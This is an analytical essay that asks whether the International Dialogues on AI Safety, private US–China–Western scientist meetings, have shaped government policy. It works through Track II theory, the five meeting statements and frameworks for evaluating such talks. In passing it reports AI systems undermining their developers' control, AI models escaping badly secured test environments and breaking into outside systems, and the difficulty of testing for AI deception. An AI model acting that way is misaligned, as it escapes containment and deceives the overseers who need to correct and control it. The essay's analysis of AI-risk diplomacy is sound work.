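# Judging whether scientist dialogues on AI risk influence government policy

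## The dialogues, their statements and the meaning of Track II

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings at which senior computer scientists from China, North America and Europe discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and sign a joint text on what governments and companies should do about them. The series began in England in October 2023 and had held five meetings by the spring of 2026. Private institutions organise the meetings, the participants speak for themselves, and nothing they sign binds a government. The Safe AI Forum, the American non-profit that runs the series, hopes the meetings will lead the major powers to coordinate to minimise extreme risks from AI.

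Diplomats call such talks Track II, and they had argued for decades about what these talks achieve before anyone held one on AI.

### The three tracks

Track I is official diplomacy between governments. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, a guide from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), starts with how most people picture it, as two delegations shaking hands, sitting down at a table and negotiating an agreement.

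Track II is policy discussion between people who do not represent their governments, such as scientists and former officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase in 1981 for informal contact between members of hostile groups or nations who want to develop strategies, influence public opinion and organise people and resources in ways that might help settle a conflict. The usual example of success is the 1993 Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), grew out of unofficial discussions that later became official negotiations.

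Track 1.5 lies between Track I and Track II. Serving officials take part, but in a private or quasi-official capacity. Some writers also count meetings where private persons attend under something close to instructions from their governments. One example is a US–China nuclear dialogue, described by NTI, that brings together think-tank experts, retired officials, and active government and military officials.

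Peter Jones writes in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that the term "defies easy definition" and that this is partly a strength, since a loose concept can fit different conflicts. But the looseness makes it harder to judge whether a dialogue influenced policy. If a serving official took part and signed the statement, an official has endorsed the idea before any policy has changed. The AI dialogues have this problem in a mild form. An assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, signed the 2024 Venice statement, which on a strict reading makes Venice a Track 1.5 meeting. However, most of the signatories were academics, and writers on the subject generally class the series as Track II.

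The organisers deliberately chose the Track II model, which puts scientists in the same class as retired ambassadors. On 31 October 2023, the month of the first meeting, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who wanted to run such events. Fynn Heide was the press contact for that first meeting and went on to lead the Safe AI Forum, so the guide is a fair record of how at least one organiser thought. It describes a dialogue on catastrophic risks from AI systems that do not pursue the goals their makers intended. The dialogue would include people from American and Chinese institutions, most of them with a technical background, and nobody who officially represented a government. The guide takes its test of membership from Jones, under which participants may have links to officials but speak in a personal capacity.

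Their precedent was nuclear arms control, where international networks of experts seem to have helped governments to cooperate. At the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists from both blocs, Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. Guest and colleagues expected the same of Chinese participants in AI dialogues, since the Chinese state probably has more political influence over universities and companies. They cite the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receives state funding and builds advanced models. Its chairman signed the first IDAIS statement. A meeting that is Track II for the guests from Berkeley can therefore be closer to Track 1.5 for those from Beijing. The Chinese participants may find it easier to carry a message home, but harder to say anything their government would dislike.

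The guide also advises organisers to encourage a joint search for the truth and avoid an atmosphere of negotiation. It recommends that they keep who said what confidential and consider publishing a summary, so that experts and officials in each country learn that the other side is worried too. IDAIS went further and published agreed texts with the signatories' names.

Other unofficial dialogues work in much the same way. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), issued in Beijing in October 2025, resulted from an eighth round of off-the-record talks between former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and security. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*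 (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of such talks had risen since 2023, while the two governments also signed the same declarations and UN resolutions, held one round of official talks on AI, and agreed to limit AI's role in the control of nuclear weapons. Any claim that the scientists influenced policy has to account for these official contacts.

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argued, as national approaches to AI safety were drifting apart, that talks between scientists can make the subject less political, bring in more countries and improve shared understanding of the science. Talks could fully succeed in making the subject less political and improving shared understanding without any government changing its policy.

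### Five meetings

A March 2026 copy of the organisers' page, International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, covers the first four meetings and lists a fifth for early 2026. The fifth took place on 17–19 April 2026 at the Royal Society in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

| Meeting | Date | Place | Hosts and partners |
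|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, then part of FAR.AI |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
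| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang founded the series and convened the first meeting. Bengio, of Montreal, and Yao, of Tsinghua, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, organised the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum began as a FAR.AI project and became independent in the second half of 2024.

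**Ditchley Park, 2023.** The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the partners. The organisers' page wrongly dates the meeting to 31 October. That is the date of the press release, which says the group met "earlier this month", and FAR.AI had already announced the results on 30 October in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Neither release gives the exact day of the meeting. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* wrongly places it at Bletchley Park, probably because the British government held its AI Safety Summit there on 1 and 2 November.

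The scientists timed their statement for that summit because they wanted to "inform intergovernmental processes". They called for developers to register any model above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and for governments to monitor large data centres, track incidents and require independent audits. They also wanted clear red lines, meaning things no AI system may do or be able to do. A system that crossed one would have to be shut down at once, along with every copy. They called on leading developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. Neither release names an official who received the statement.

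**Beijing, 2024.** The signatories at Ditchley had called for red lines but hadn't specified them. The group specified them five months later in Beijing, by which time Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, had joined. The signatories wanted a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their makers, and on systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. International Dialogues on AI Safety, which organised the meeting, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it doesn't name them or their ministries. The conversation was private, and the officials may have expressed enthusiasm out of politeness.

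**Venice, 2024.** The third meeting turned to enforcement. FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), sets out three proposals. States would make emergency agreements, under which their AI safety authorities would commit to model registration, incident reports, tripwires and contingency plans. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, before deploying any model above set thresholds, and independent auditors would check it. Governments and philanthropists would fund research into ways for one state to verify safety claims made by developers and perhaps by other states. All three proposals rested on the idea that AI safety is a "global public good", a phrase the scientists had already used at Ditchley. FAR.AI's account gives 6 September as the start of the meeting, a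 day later than the organisers do.

According to the organisers' press release, EIN Presswire's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), the group then presented the Venice statement to policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland. FAR.AI mentions "former heads of state" in the audience, but Robinson is the only audience member either account names. She had long since left office, and she also signed the statement.

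**Shanghai, 2025.** By July 2025 the scientists thought that one of the Beijing red lines was already at risk of being crossed. They pointed to growing evidence that some AI systems undermine their developers' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require safety evaluations, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring before and after release. They also asked for global, verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They wanted research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers need not add safety afterwards. Senior Chinese officials and technology executives heard the proposals after the technical sessions. As in Beijing, the organisers do not name them.

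**London, 2026.** The fifth statement is about what criminals, terrorists and lone individuals might do with AI systems, whereas the first four dealt largely with what the systems might do of their own accord. The signatories predicted that non-state actors with very few resources would gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, a forecast that anyone can check in the spring of 2027. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

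The signatories' requests were more practical than before, and aimed more at what each state can do at home. They asked governments to harden hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, and asked each of the leading AI jurisdictions to build its own capacity to test models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, delay, and to write these into a "legal compact" because voluntary promises are not enough. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so that nobody can buy the makings of a pathogen unchecked. They gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination.

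Tsinghua published the text in Chinese and English on 27 May, and a second report, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), followed on 3 June. Neither mentions a presentation to officials, which is odd after the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai dialogues. A briefing may have happened in private, but until someone documents one, the London statement has no known official recipient.

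The participants publish each statement in English and Chinese, and the versions do not always agree. In the English text from Ditchley, developers "should" demonstrate to regulators that their systems will not cross the red lines. In the Chinese text they *must* do so, in order to obtain the regulators' approval. In the English version of the London statement, the signatories ask states to "commit to prevention efforts", while in the Chinese version they ask them to commit to preventing the threats together. The closing appeal refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. Some of these differences surely come from loose translation, but anyone looking for the scientists' wording in a Chinese regulation has to start from the Chinese text, which may contain a stronger request than the English.

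Some of the founders' circle have since turned to an open letter. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, published it on 13 October 2026, calling for an international body to oversee containment standards and a registry of serious security incidents. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they wrote after several incidents in which AI models had got out of badly secured test environments and broken into outside systems, and after six American companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House with no formal enforcement mechanism. The letter shares signatories and a cause with the dialogues, so readers could easily credit it to them by mistake, but the news account does not connect it with IDAIS.

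### Science processes that governments mandate or host

The dialogues are just as easy to confuse with a second group of activities, in which many of the same scientists write about the same risks at the request of governments.

The oldest is the International AI Safety Report. According to the UK government's statement as chair (2023), the countries at the Bletchley summit agreed on 2 November 2023 to support a "State of the Science" report under Bengio's leadership. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes the current arrangement, in which twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel, while more than a hundred experts contributed and alone decided the content. The British government published the volume (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026) in a research series of its science ministry. The report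 summarises evidence, whereas the IDAIS signatories tell governments what to do.

General Assembly resolution 79/325 set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum where the United Nations' scientific panel on AI presents its findings to governments. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the Dialogue as a platform for governments and all other interested parties. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2026) reported that the panel presented its findings at the first session, in Geneva in July 2026.

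Singapore hosts its own process. A scientific exchange on AI safety in 2025 produced the first Singapore Consensus, a text on research priorities, and a second exchange in May 2026 produced Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). The declared purpose was to drive public and private investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with what AI can do. This is the process most similar to IDAIS, since scientists from China and the West agree on a text, and contributors to the 2026 edition included people from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI safety institute. But here a government called the meeting. When Singapore later funds something on the list, records link the host to the budget, so there is no need to establish separately whether any official read the document.

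The influence of IDAIS on government policy is hard to judge, partly because some participants also work on other reports about AI risk. Bengio convenes the dialogues and chairs the report that governments commissioned. Robert Trager of Oxford and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum signed the Venice and Shanghai statements and contributed to the Singapore text of 2025. A minister who repeats an idea they all hold may have got it from a private dinner in Beijing or from a report her own ministry helped to set up, and her words would be the same either way. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines among his four priorities at the Geneva session. The scientists at Ditchley had asked for red lines almost three years earlier, but by 2026 many other people had too.

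Zhang said after Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a credible reference when drawing up policies and regulations. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits Track II texts such as those from Ditchley and Beijing with informing later official negotiations. But Zhang is a founder of the series, and "informed" could mean anything from changing a clause to being among a delegate's papers. Governments do sometimes act in ways the scientists would like. In October 2026, two days before the open letter, the Trump administration lifted its block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. Six months earlier, the London signatories had asked for testing before release. They may have helped bring the change about, or it may have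 happened for unrelated reasons.

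## Deciding what a dialogue is supposed to change

Whether a dialogue was effective depends on what somebody claimed it would do. A scientist may be pleased that colleagues from Beijing and Montreal agreed on a text, while the foundation that funded the meeting may have wanted a law. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) concluded in *Track 2 Dialogues*, an evidence review for USIP, that no single definition of success fits all such talks, because success means different things to the people involved. Until the organisers write down what they claim the dialogue will change, nobody can judge whether it was effective or show that the claim was wrong.

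Many organisers never write down what their dialogue is supposed to change. Carstarphen and Shapiro (2016), in *USIP Report on Dialogue Projects and Transfer*, evaluated 105 dialogue projects that USIP had funded and found an explicit theory of change in only 28 per cent of them. A theory of change explains how and why a project's activities should produce the intended result. Under pressure to win funding, some project leaders also promised more than they could deliver with their time and money, which made their projects look like failures next to those whose leaders had promised less.

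Whether IDAIS has succeeded so far depends on its aim. All five meetings have produced an agreed text, but they have fallen well short of the coordination between major powers that the Safe AI Forum hopes for. Judging IDAIS by either aim would not help a funder decide whether to pay for a sixth meeting.

### A ladder of outcomes

Most claims for a dialogue fall into one of four groups, which form a rough ladder from the easiest to achieve to the hardest.

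| Outcome | What an evaluator could observe | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Participants change their views | Different answers to the same questions before and after the meeting, and again some months later; new joint work | Days for the change itself, six months to a year to see whether it lasts |
| Ideas reach officials | Named officials attend a briefing; a memo, speech or meeting record contains the scientists' proposal | Days to a few months |
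| An official text or act changes | A law, budget, treaty clause or negotiating position differs from the earlier version | Months for a summit text, years for a law, perhaps decades for a treaty |
| The danger falls | Fewer AI systems can do what the red lines forbid; developers delay or withdraw systems that fail tests | Years, and perhaps never directly |

The timings are rough, and past cases vary widely. The psychologist Herbert Kelman ran private workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians through the 1970s and 1980s. According to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, observers widely credit them with preparing the ground for the 1993 Oslo accords. An evaluator who had looked for an official text in 1980 would have found none and might have closed the programme. But as Carstarphen and Shapiro point out, many dialogues that look promising at the time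 lead nowhere, so willingness to wait isn't evidence that a dialogue is working.

The four outcomes need not happen in order. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to Chinese officials on the second day, and they could have done so even if no scientist had changed their mind on the first. An official text can also change while the danger stays the same. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the text from that meeting, says that no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses. A government could copy that sentence into law, and developers could still ignore it.

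Claims that a dialogue reduced the danger itself are close to impossible to settle. The break-ins by AI models before the 2026 open letter suggest that the danger has grown, but it might have grown faster without the dialogues, and nobody can observe that alternative. Carstarphen and Shapiro warn that the effects of a single dialogue project are usually too small to show up across a whole society, and the same surely holds for a meeting of a few dozen scientists. An assessment of influence on government should look mostly at whether ideas reached officials and whether an official text or act then changed.

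### Seven ways the talks might work

The ladder doesn't explain how a conversation among scientists would lead to any of these outcomes. A report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, sets out seven mechanisms, drawing on the history of Track II and on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers. The charity has a reason to find unofficial dialogue promising, because it also funds such talks. It has made or advised on grants that include $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue with China on AI and €115,000 for a US–China session on AI and biological risks, and it recommended that donors fund FAR.AI, then the umbrella organisation for IDAIS. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the report, is fairly open about its limits. He describes how dialogues *can* work, says he has only partly validated the seven mechanisms, and declines to rank them by importance,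 though he calls one the strongest.

Ruhl starts with information exchange. Rival states that cannot see each other's intentions may arm against threats that do not exist. After the United States renounced biological weapons, Soviet decision makers apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, who worked in the Soviet programme before defecting, wrote that they took American defensive research at Fort Detrick as evidence of a hidden offensive programme, and they went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ruhl thinks more contact between experts might have prevented this. The IDAIS statements contain very little information of this kind, since the signatories describe what they fear from AI in general and disclose almost nothing about what either country is building. Participants may learn more in informal conversation, but an evaluator would have to find a government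 that revised its assessment of the other side because of something a participant had heard.

"Diplomatic subsidy" is Ruhl's term for technical and preparatory work that outsiders do because diplomats lack the time, money or expertise. His best example comes from the negotiations to ban nuclear tests. Both sides needed a way to tell secret explosions from earthquakes, and the Soviets disliked the American proposal for inspectors on the ground. Participants in the Pugwash Conferences suggested sealed seismic detectors, or "black boxes". Governments never used them, but President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission credited Pugwash with a breakthrough in the deadlocked talks.

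In the AI series, the 2024 Venice meeting came closest to this. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for an international body to ensure that states carry out the emergency measures they have agreed. It also calls for research into verification, which concerns the same problem as the black boxes, but it proposes no device. The Beijing text is vaguer still in places. For example, it calls for governments to register models above "certain compute or capability thresholds" but gives no number. A diplomat could use either text as a list of topics but could not negotiate from it.

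Dialogues may also create a community of experts who understand both the technology and the other country, and whom governments can later consult or hire. IDAIS has at least brought some of the same people back. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao as a signatory at Ditchley, Beijing and Venice, and Geoffrey Hinton at the last two. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the 24 Beijing signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and British government officials. However, Yao and Hinton were among the most famous computer scientists alive before the series began, so governments did not need IDAIS to find them. Better evidence would be a younger researcher who met foreign colleagues through the dialogues and later took a government post or joined a delegation. The Beijing signatories asked for visiting researcher programmes, which might produce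 such people.

Many organisers hope above all to influence Track I negotiations. Their participants may become negotiators, or officials may ask them to float an idea so that nobody loses face if the other side rejects it. Ruhl cites a study by Tobias Böhmelt suggesting that official mediation is about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial tracks support it. Ruhl calls this weak evidence, because disputes that are easier to settle may also attract more mediators. The scientists at Ditchley timed their statement for the Bletchley summit, so they clearly had this mechanism in mind. To show that it worked, their organisers would need to trace an item on an official agenda, or a line in a negotiating brief, to the meeting.

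Unofficial talks can also serve as a hedge against political change. If a government that wanted cooperation loses an election, unofficial participants can carry on until a more willing one takes office, perhaps with help from officials who have just lost their jobs. Ruhl gives the example of Henry Kissinger, who attended Pugwash meetings in the 1960s. In 1967 a Czech contact from those circles surprised him with the news that the Soviets feared a rapprochement between Washington and Beijing. Two years later Kissinger was national security adviser and could act on it. But Ruhl concedes that Kissinger knew European history well enough to have thought of playing the two communist powers against each other without help. The Venice signatories expressed a similar hope when they asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from the contest over AI capabilities. Any hedge here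 lies in the meetings, though, because a text cannot keep a channel open between governments. The meetings did continue after the American administration changed in 2025.

Ruhl considers raising an issue the strongest mechanism, and gives the Beijing statement as an example. Officials are busy with urgent matters and may not know that a distant danger deserves their attention. A warning signed by eminent scientists from rival countries is harder for either government to dismiss as a trick to slow it down. Ruhl also argues that a few well-placed listeners may be enough in a centralised state. He relies on Matthew Evangelista's history of Pugwash, in which Soviet reformers who won the general secretary's support could prevail over the military and its allies. He is unsure how far this lesson applies to China, and he sees a risk that officials there will come to see the whole issue as a foreign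 idea.

All five IDAIS statements fit this mechanism best. It is also the easiest to claim without proof, because many other people were warning about AI in the same years. An evaluator would want records showing that a named official raised a specific point after a briefing but not before it.

Finally, participants may pass messages in a crisis. A former American policymaker told Ruhl that in 2020, when parts of the Chinese military feared an American attack in the South China Sea, Chinese officials signalled their alarm through unofficial dialogues. The message reached the Pentagon, whose leaders used an official telephone line to reassure them. The account of how the message travelled depends on one unnamed person, but if it is right, the unofficial talks were worth far more than they cost. No IDAIS statement sets up such a channel among the participants, though the Venice signatories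 did ask governments to write a global contingency plan for severe AI incidents. Nobody will know whether Yao would ring Bengio in an emergency, or whether either could then reach a minister, until there is an emergency or someone runs an exercise.

### What reviews of earlier dialogues found

The mechanisms are plausible, but research on earlier dialogues supports some parts of them much better than others. Fisher and colleagues carried out a meta-synthesis, a qualitative method that looks for common themes across studies with different designs. To keep the review manageable, they considered only dialogue between groups in escalated, long-running conflicts over identity, such as the one between Israelis and Palestinians.

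The best evidence is about how dialogues affect their participants. Most dialogues appear to have changed how participants thought and felt about each other, and empathy and trust usually rose. But few researchers measured behaviour, and few ran randomised experiments, which are the most reliable way to detect such changes. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment by Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren in which contact between members of religious groups in conflict barely reduced prejudice but made people more generous and less inclined to discriminate. A questionnaire about attitudes alone would have missed these changes in behaviour. Researchers also know little about how trust grows. One study documented more trust after a dialogue between Georgians and Abkhaz, but its authors could not explain much about why.

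Studies have produced conflicting results on whether these changes last. Some researchers found that the gains disappeared once participants went home, especially where the conflict continued. A survey on the last afternoon of a meeting is therefore poor evidence of lasting change.

The evidence is weakest on transfer, the passage of ideas, people or relationships from a dialogue into official policy, negotiations or public opinion. Most of it comes from single case studies, with a few comparisons of several cases. According to these studies, dialogues have supplied negotiations with maps, fresh proposals and people who already knew the other side. The studies also suggest that timing and closeness to decision makers matter, though closeness has drawbacks. But people tend to write case studies of dialogues that seem to have had an effect, so the literature probably overrepresents successes.

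Carstarphen and Shapiro cover more cases in less detail. They coded more than 600 file reports on the 105 projects, which ran between 1992 and 2015, and interviewed 129 people about 23 of them in Colombia, Pakistan, Israel and the Palestinian territories. No model of transfer clearly beat the others. Projects that used several methods of transfer succeeded more often, and dialogue combined with training and with action or advocacy tended to achieve more transfer than dialogue alone. Organisers in 74 per cent of projects distributed some product, such as a report or a film, but successful projects did not rely on that as their main method. The product of an IDAIS dialogue is its statement. By this standard, the briefings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai were probably worth more than the published texts, and the London dialogue, which has no known briefing, looks weaker.

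Only 14 of the 105 projects are comparable to IDAIS. In these, academics, experts and similar people met, often after doing research, and then took recommendations to those in power. In another 71, participants mainly tried to influence their peers and their own communities, and in the remaining 20, senior leaders tried to influence other decision makers. USIP also reported, in its digest of the evaluation, that projects since about 2000 had done better as organisers moved away from elites and towards the grassroots. That trend seems to count against a dialogue among Turing Award winners, but some of the improvement may come from better record-keeping, because Carstarphen and Shapiro had much thinner files on the older projects.

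Their data have other weaknesses, which they acknowledge. They relied mostly on self-reports from project leaders and participants. Most projects had no measurements from before the dialogue began and no evidence of what would have happened without it. An organiser citing the study in support of scientist dialogues can fairly say little more than that a published text is not enough by itself.

### Standards from violent conflicts, applied to scientists

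Much of the research on dialogue starts from the idea that contact reduces prejudice between hostile groups, but the participants at Ditchley were computer scientists and policy experts who read the same journals and in some cases had known each other's work for decades. Ruhl mentions a 2006 meta-analysis that found less prejudice where there was more contact, with an average correlation of −0.215, but he does not rest his case on it. States can have real conflicts of interest that personal warmth does not remove, and a change in a few individuals may never spread to a nation. The United States and China are competing for an advantage in AI that both governments want, regardless of what Yao and Bengio think of each other.

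Agreement among the participants causes a second problem for the standard measures, because organisers invited people who were already worried about advanced AI. If an evaluator had asked the signatories before and after Ditchley whether AI might be catastrophic, most would have said yes both times. Neither the lack of change nor the high level of agreement would prove anything about the dialogue's effect. The people who needed persuading, such as officials who care more about winning the AI race and executives with a product to launch, were mostly absent.

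A better measure would be how specific the agreement became. The red lines went from an undefined phrase at Ditchley to a list of five in Beijing, and an outsider can verify that change by reading the texts. An evaluator could also ask whether each side's beliefs about the other changed. A Chinese scientist who was already alarmed might become convinced that the Americans were equally alarmed and not bluffing, and could then tell a ministry so.

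The biggest difference between dialogues on civil wars and dialogues on AI is the role of companies. In a civil war, governments and armed groups can stop the fighting, so researchers look at whether a dialogue's results carry over into negotiations and public opinion. With advanced AI, a handful of developers decide what to build and when to release it. The Beijing signatories repeated the Ditchley call for developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and a company could meet that target without any law. A government could also sign an agreement that changed nothing in the laboratories. Companies have a financial reason to resist delays. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's summary of Singapore's 2026 scientific exchange gives the growth in revenue from the most advanced models as more than 400 per cent in a year, and a developer who pauses for safety tests gives up some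 of that revenue.

The ladder therefore needs a parallel set of observations for companies: whether a chief executive received the proposals, and whether the company then changed its safety budget, testing or release rules. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that company heads, including 01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee, attended the second day in Beijing. If 01.AI had later changed its testing, IDAIS could claim some success with a company, but the claim about government policy would still need its own evidence.

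The danger also has to be measured differently than in a war, where evaluators can count deaths or broken ceasefires. The Beijing red lines concern what an AI system *should not be able to do*, and scientists are still developing tests for this. The line on deception is especially hard to test, because a system that crossed it would consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its own dangers. The signatories asked for methods of measurement to be ready before there is any serious risk of a system crossing the lines. Until such methods exist, no measurements can support a claim that the dialogues have made AI safer.

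Other standards still apply with little change. Evaluators should separate what happened to participants from what happened to policy, expect more than a published text, and look at both sides. Fisher and colleagues report that, in Cuhadar's comparison of four Israeli–Palestinian processes, transfer to only one party was an important obstacle, however close the participants were to decision makers. The same problem could arise over AI. If red lines entered Chinese regulations but not American ones, Chinese officials might conclude that the scientists had helped a rival. Problem-solving dialogue, another category in the review, suits AI better than reconciliation does, because the parties sometimes work on a practical danger they share, such as damage to the environment. Unfortunately for IDAIS, the evidence on problem-solving dialogue is mostly the evidence on transfer, which relies heavily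 on single cases.

### Turning "the talks built trust" into a claim that could fail

Organisers of unofficial talks very often say that the talks built trust. Ruhl complains that people say this without explaining what they mean by trust or how it leads governments to act differently. He distinguishes trust that the other side's information is accurate from trust that its intentions are harmless. An organiser has to choose which kind the talks are meant to build, and accuracy is easier to check than intentions.

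The organiser then has to say who trusts whom, and about what. For IDAIS, the claim might be that Chinese and Western participants trust each other about the results of safety tests on AI models. Trust can also fall for a good reason, such as a participant discovering that the other side is dishonest, so the claim has to include a check that the information was true. It should also cover what people do, since Scacco and Warren found that behaviour can shift while attitudes barely move. It needs a date and a comparison group, because scientists on both sides might start sharing results for reasons unconnected with the dialogue.

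After the London meeting of April 2026, the organisers could have written down a prediction for the following year. By April 2027, at least four participants from Chinese institutions and four from Western ones would have given a colleague on the other side a safety-test result before publishing it. Those colleagues would have repeated some of the tests and got the same answers, and comparable scientists who did not attend would have shared fewer results. The prediction would fail if nobody shared anything, if people shared only what they had already published, if the results turned out to be wrong, or if the scientists who did not attend shared just as much. The figure of four is arbitrary, and the organisers could defend three or six if they chose it before counting began. Participants should leave out details that would help someone build a weapon, and they could report the number of exchanges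 to the organisers without naming anyone.

Even if the claim were true, it would be about a small group of scientists and would be at the bottom of the ladder. To make a claim about governments, the organisers would have to add that, by the same date, an official in a named safety authority had received one of the shared results and used it in a decision.

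## Judging timing

Officials can ignore a proposal one year and adopt it unchanged the next, so an evaluator who only counts adoptions will credit or fault some dialogues for their timing. Political scientists have described good moments for talks in two ways. William Zartman's theory of ripeness is about whether the parties to a dispute are ready to negotiate. David Capie's work on Southeast Asia, which suits AI better, is about whether officials are looking for ideas.

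### Ripe conflicts

Zartman, an American political scientist, developed his theory in the 1980s from wars and regional conflicts that mediators had tried to end. He argued that a conflict is ripe for negotiation when two conditions hold. The parties must be in a *mutually hurting stalemate*, in which neither can win by escalating and the deadlock hurts both, though perhaps not equally. Both must also see a *way out*, meaning that each believes a negotiated settlement is possible and that the other side thinks so too, even if they don't know the terms. Both conditions depend on what the parties perceive, so a war can be unwinnable for years before the commanders on either side recognize it. Zartman thought ripeness was necessary for negotiation but not sufficient, since somebody still has to act on it.

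El Salvador is a standard example. In November 1989 left-wing guerrillas launched an offensive that reached the capital. They failed to bring down the government, and the army failed to destroy them. UN-mediated negotiations began the next year, and the two sides signed peace accords in January 1992.

The ripeness explanation would fit almost any outcome. Historians call the moment ripe because they know that the talks succeeded. If the talks had collapsed, they could have said that one side was not yet suffering enough. Zartman answered that an observer can find signs of pain before negotiations start, for instance when leaders complain in public about the cost of a war or concede that they can't win it. This is a fair answer as long as somebody collects the signs at the time, because a scholar who looks for them afterwards already knows whether the talks succeeded.

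Even with good records, the United States and China would not meet Zartman's conditions over AI. Neither government thinks it is in a stalemate. Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Dylan Welch, *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, German Marshall Fund). Beijing has objected to measures that might stop it catching up, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips.

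Competition gives governments some reasons to talk. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more room to approve discussions. Under Zartman's theory, though, a side that expects to win should be less willing to talk. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, said in July 2026 that dialogue would help Washington see how China was progressing and where it was vulnerable. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she asked how the United States could otherwise exploit those weaknesses. A government can want talks for that reason without wanting a settlement.

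Part of the harm is also still to come. Zartman thought an approaching disaster, or one the parties have just escaped, could push them to negotiate as a long deadlock does. So far, though, none of the known break-ins by AI agents has set the two countries against each other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects fatal military mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Zartman's terms, Liao expects the conflict to ripen only after the catastrophe the scientists want to prevent. He would rather governments worked out beforehand how an AI error could start or widen a war.

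### Policy windows

Capie, a political scientist in New Zealand, found that the unofficial networks advising governments in Southeast Asia were most likely to get their ideas into policy when decision makers were already looking for new ones. The region's best-known example is the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Asian and Pacific governments discuss security. The end of the Cold War had left officials unsure what would keep the region stable. In 1991 a network of Southeast Asian think tanks proposed that the foreign ministers' annual meetings with outside powers should cover security. The region's leaders took up the idea the next year, and the Forum first met in 1994. But Japan's foreign minister had made a similar proposal in 1991, so the think tanks don't deserve all the credit.

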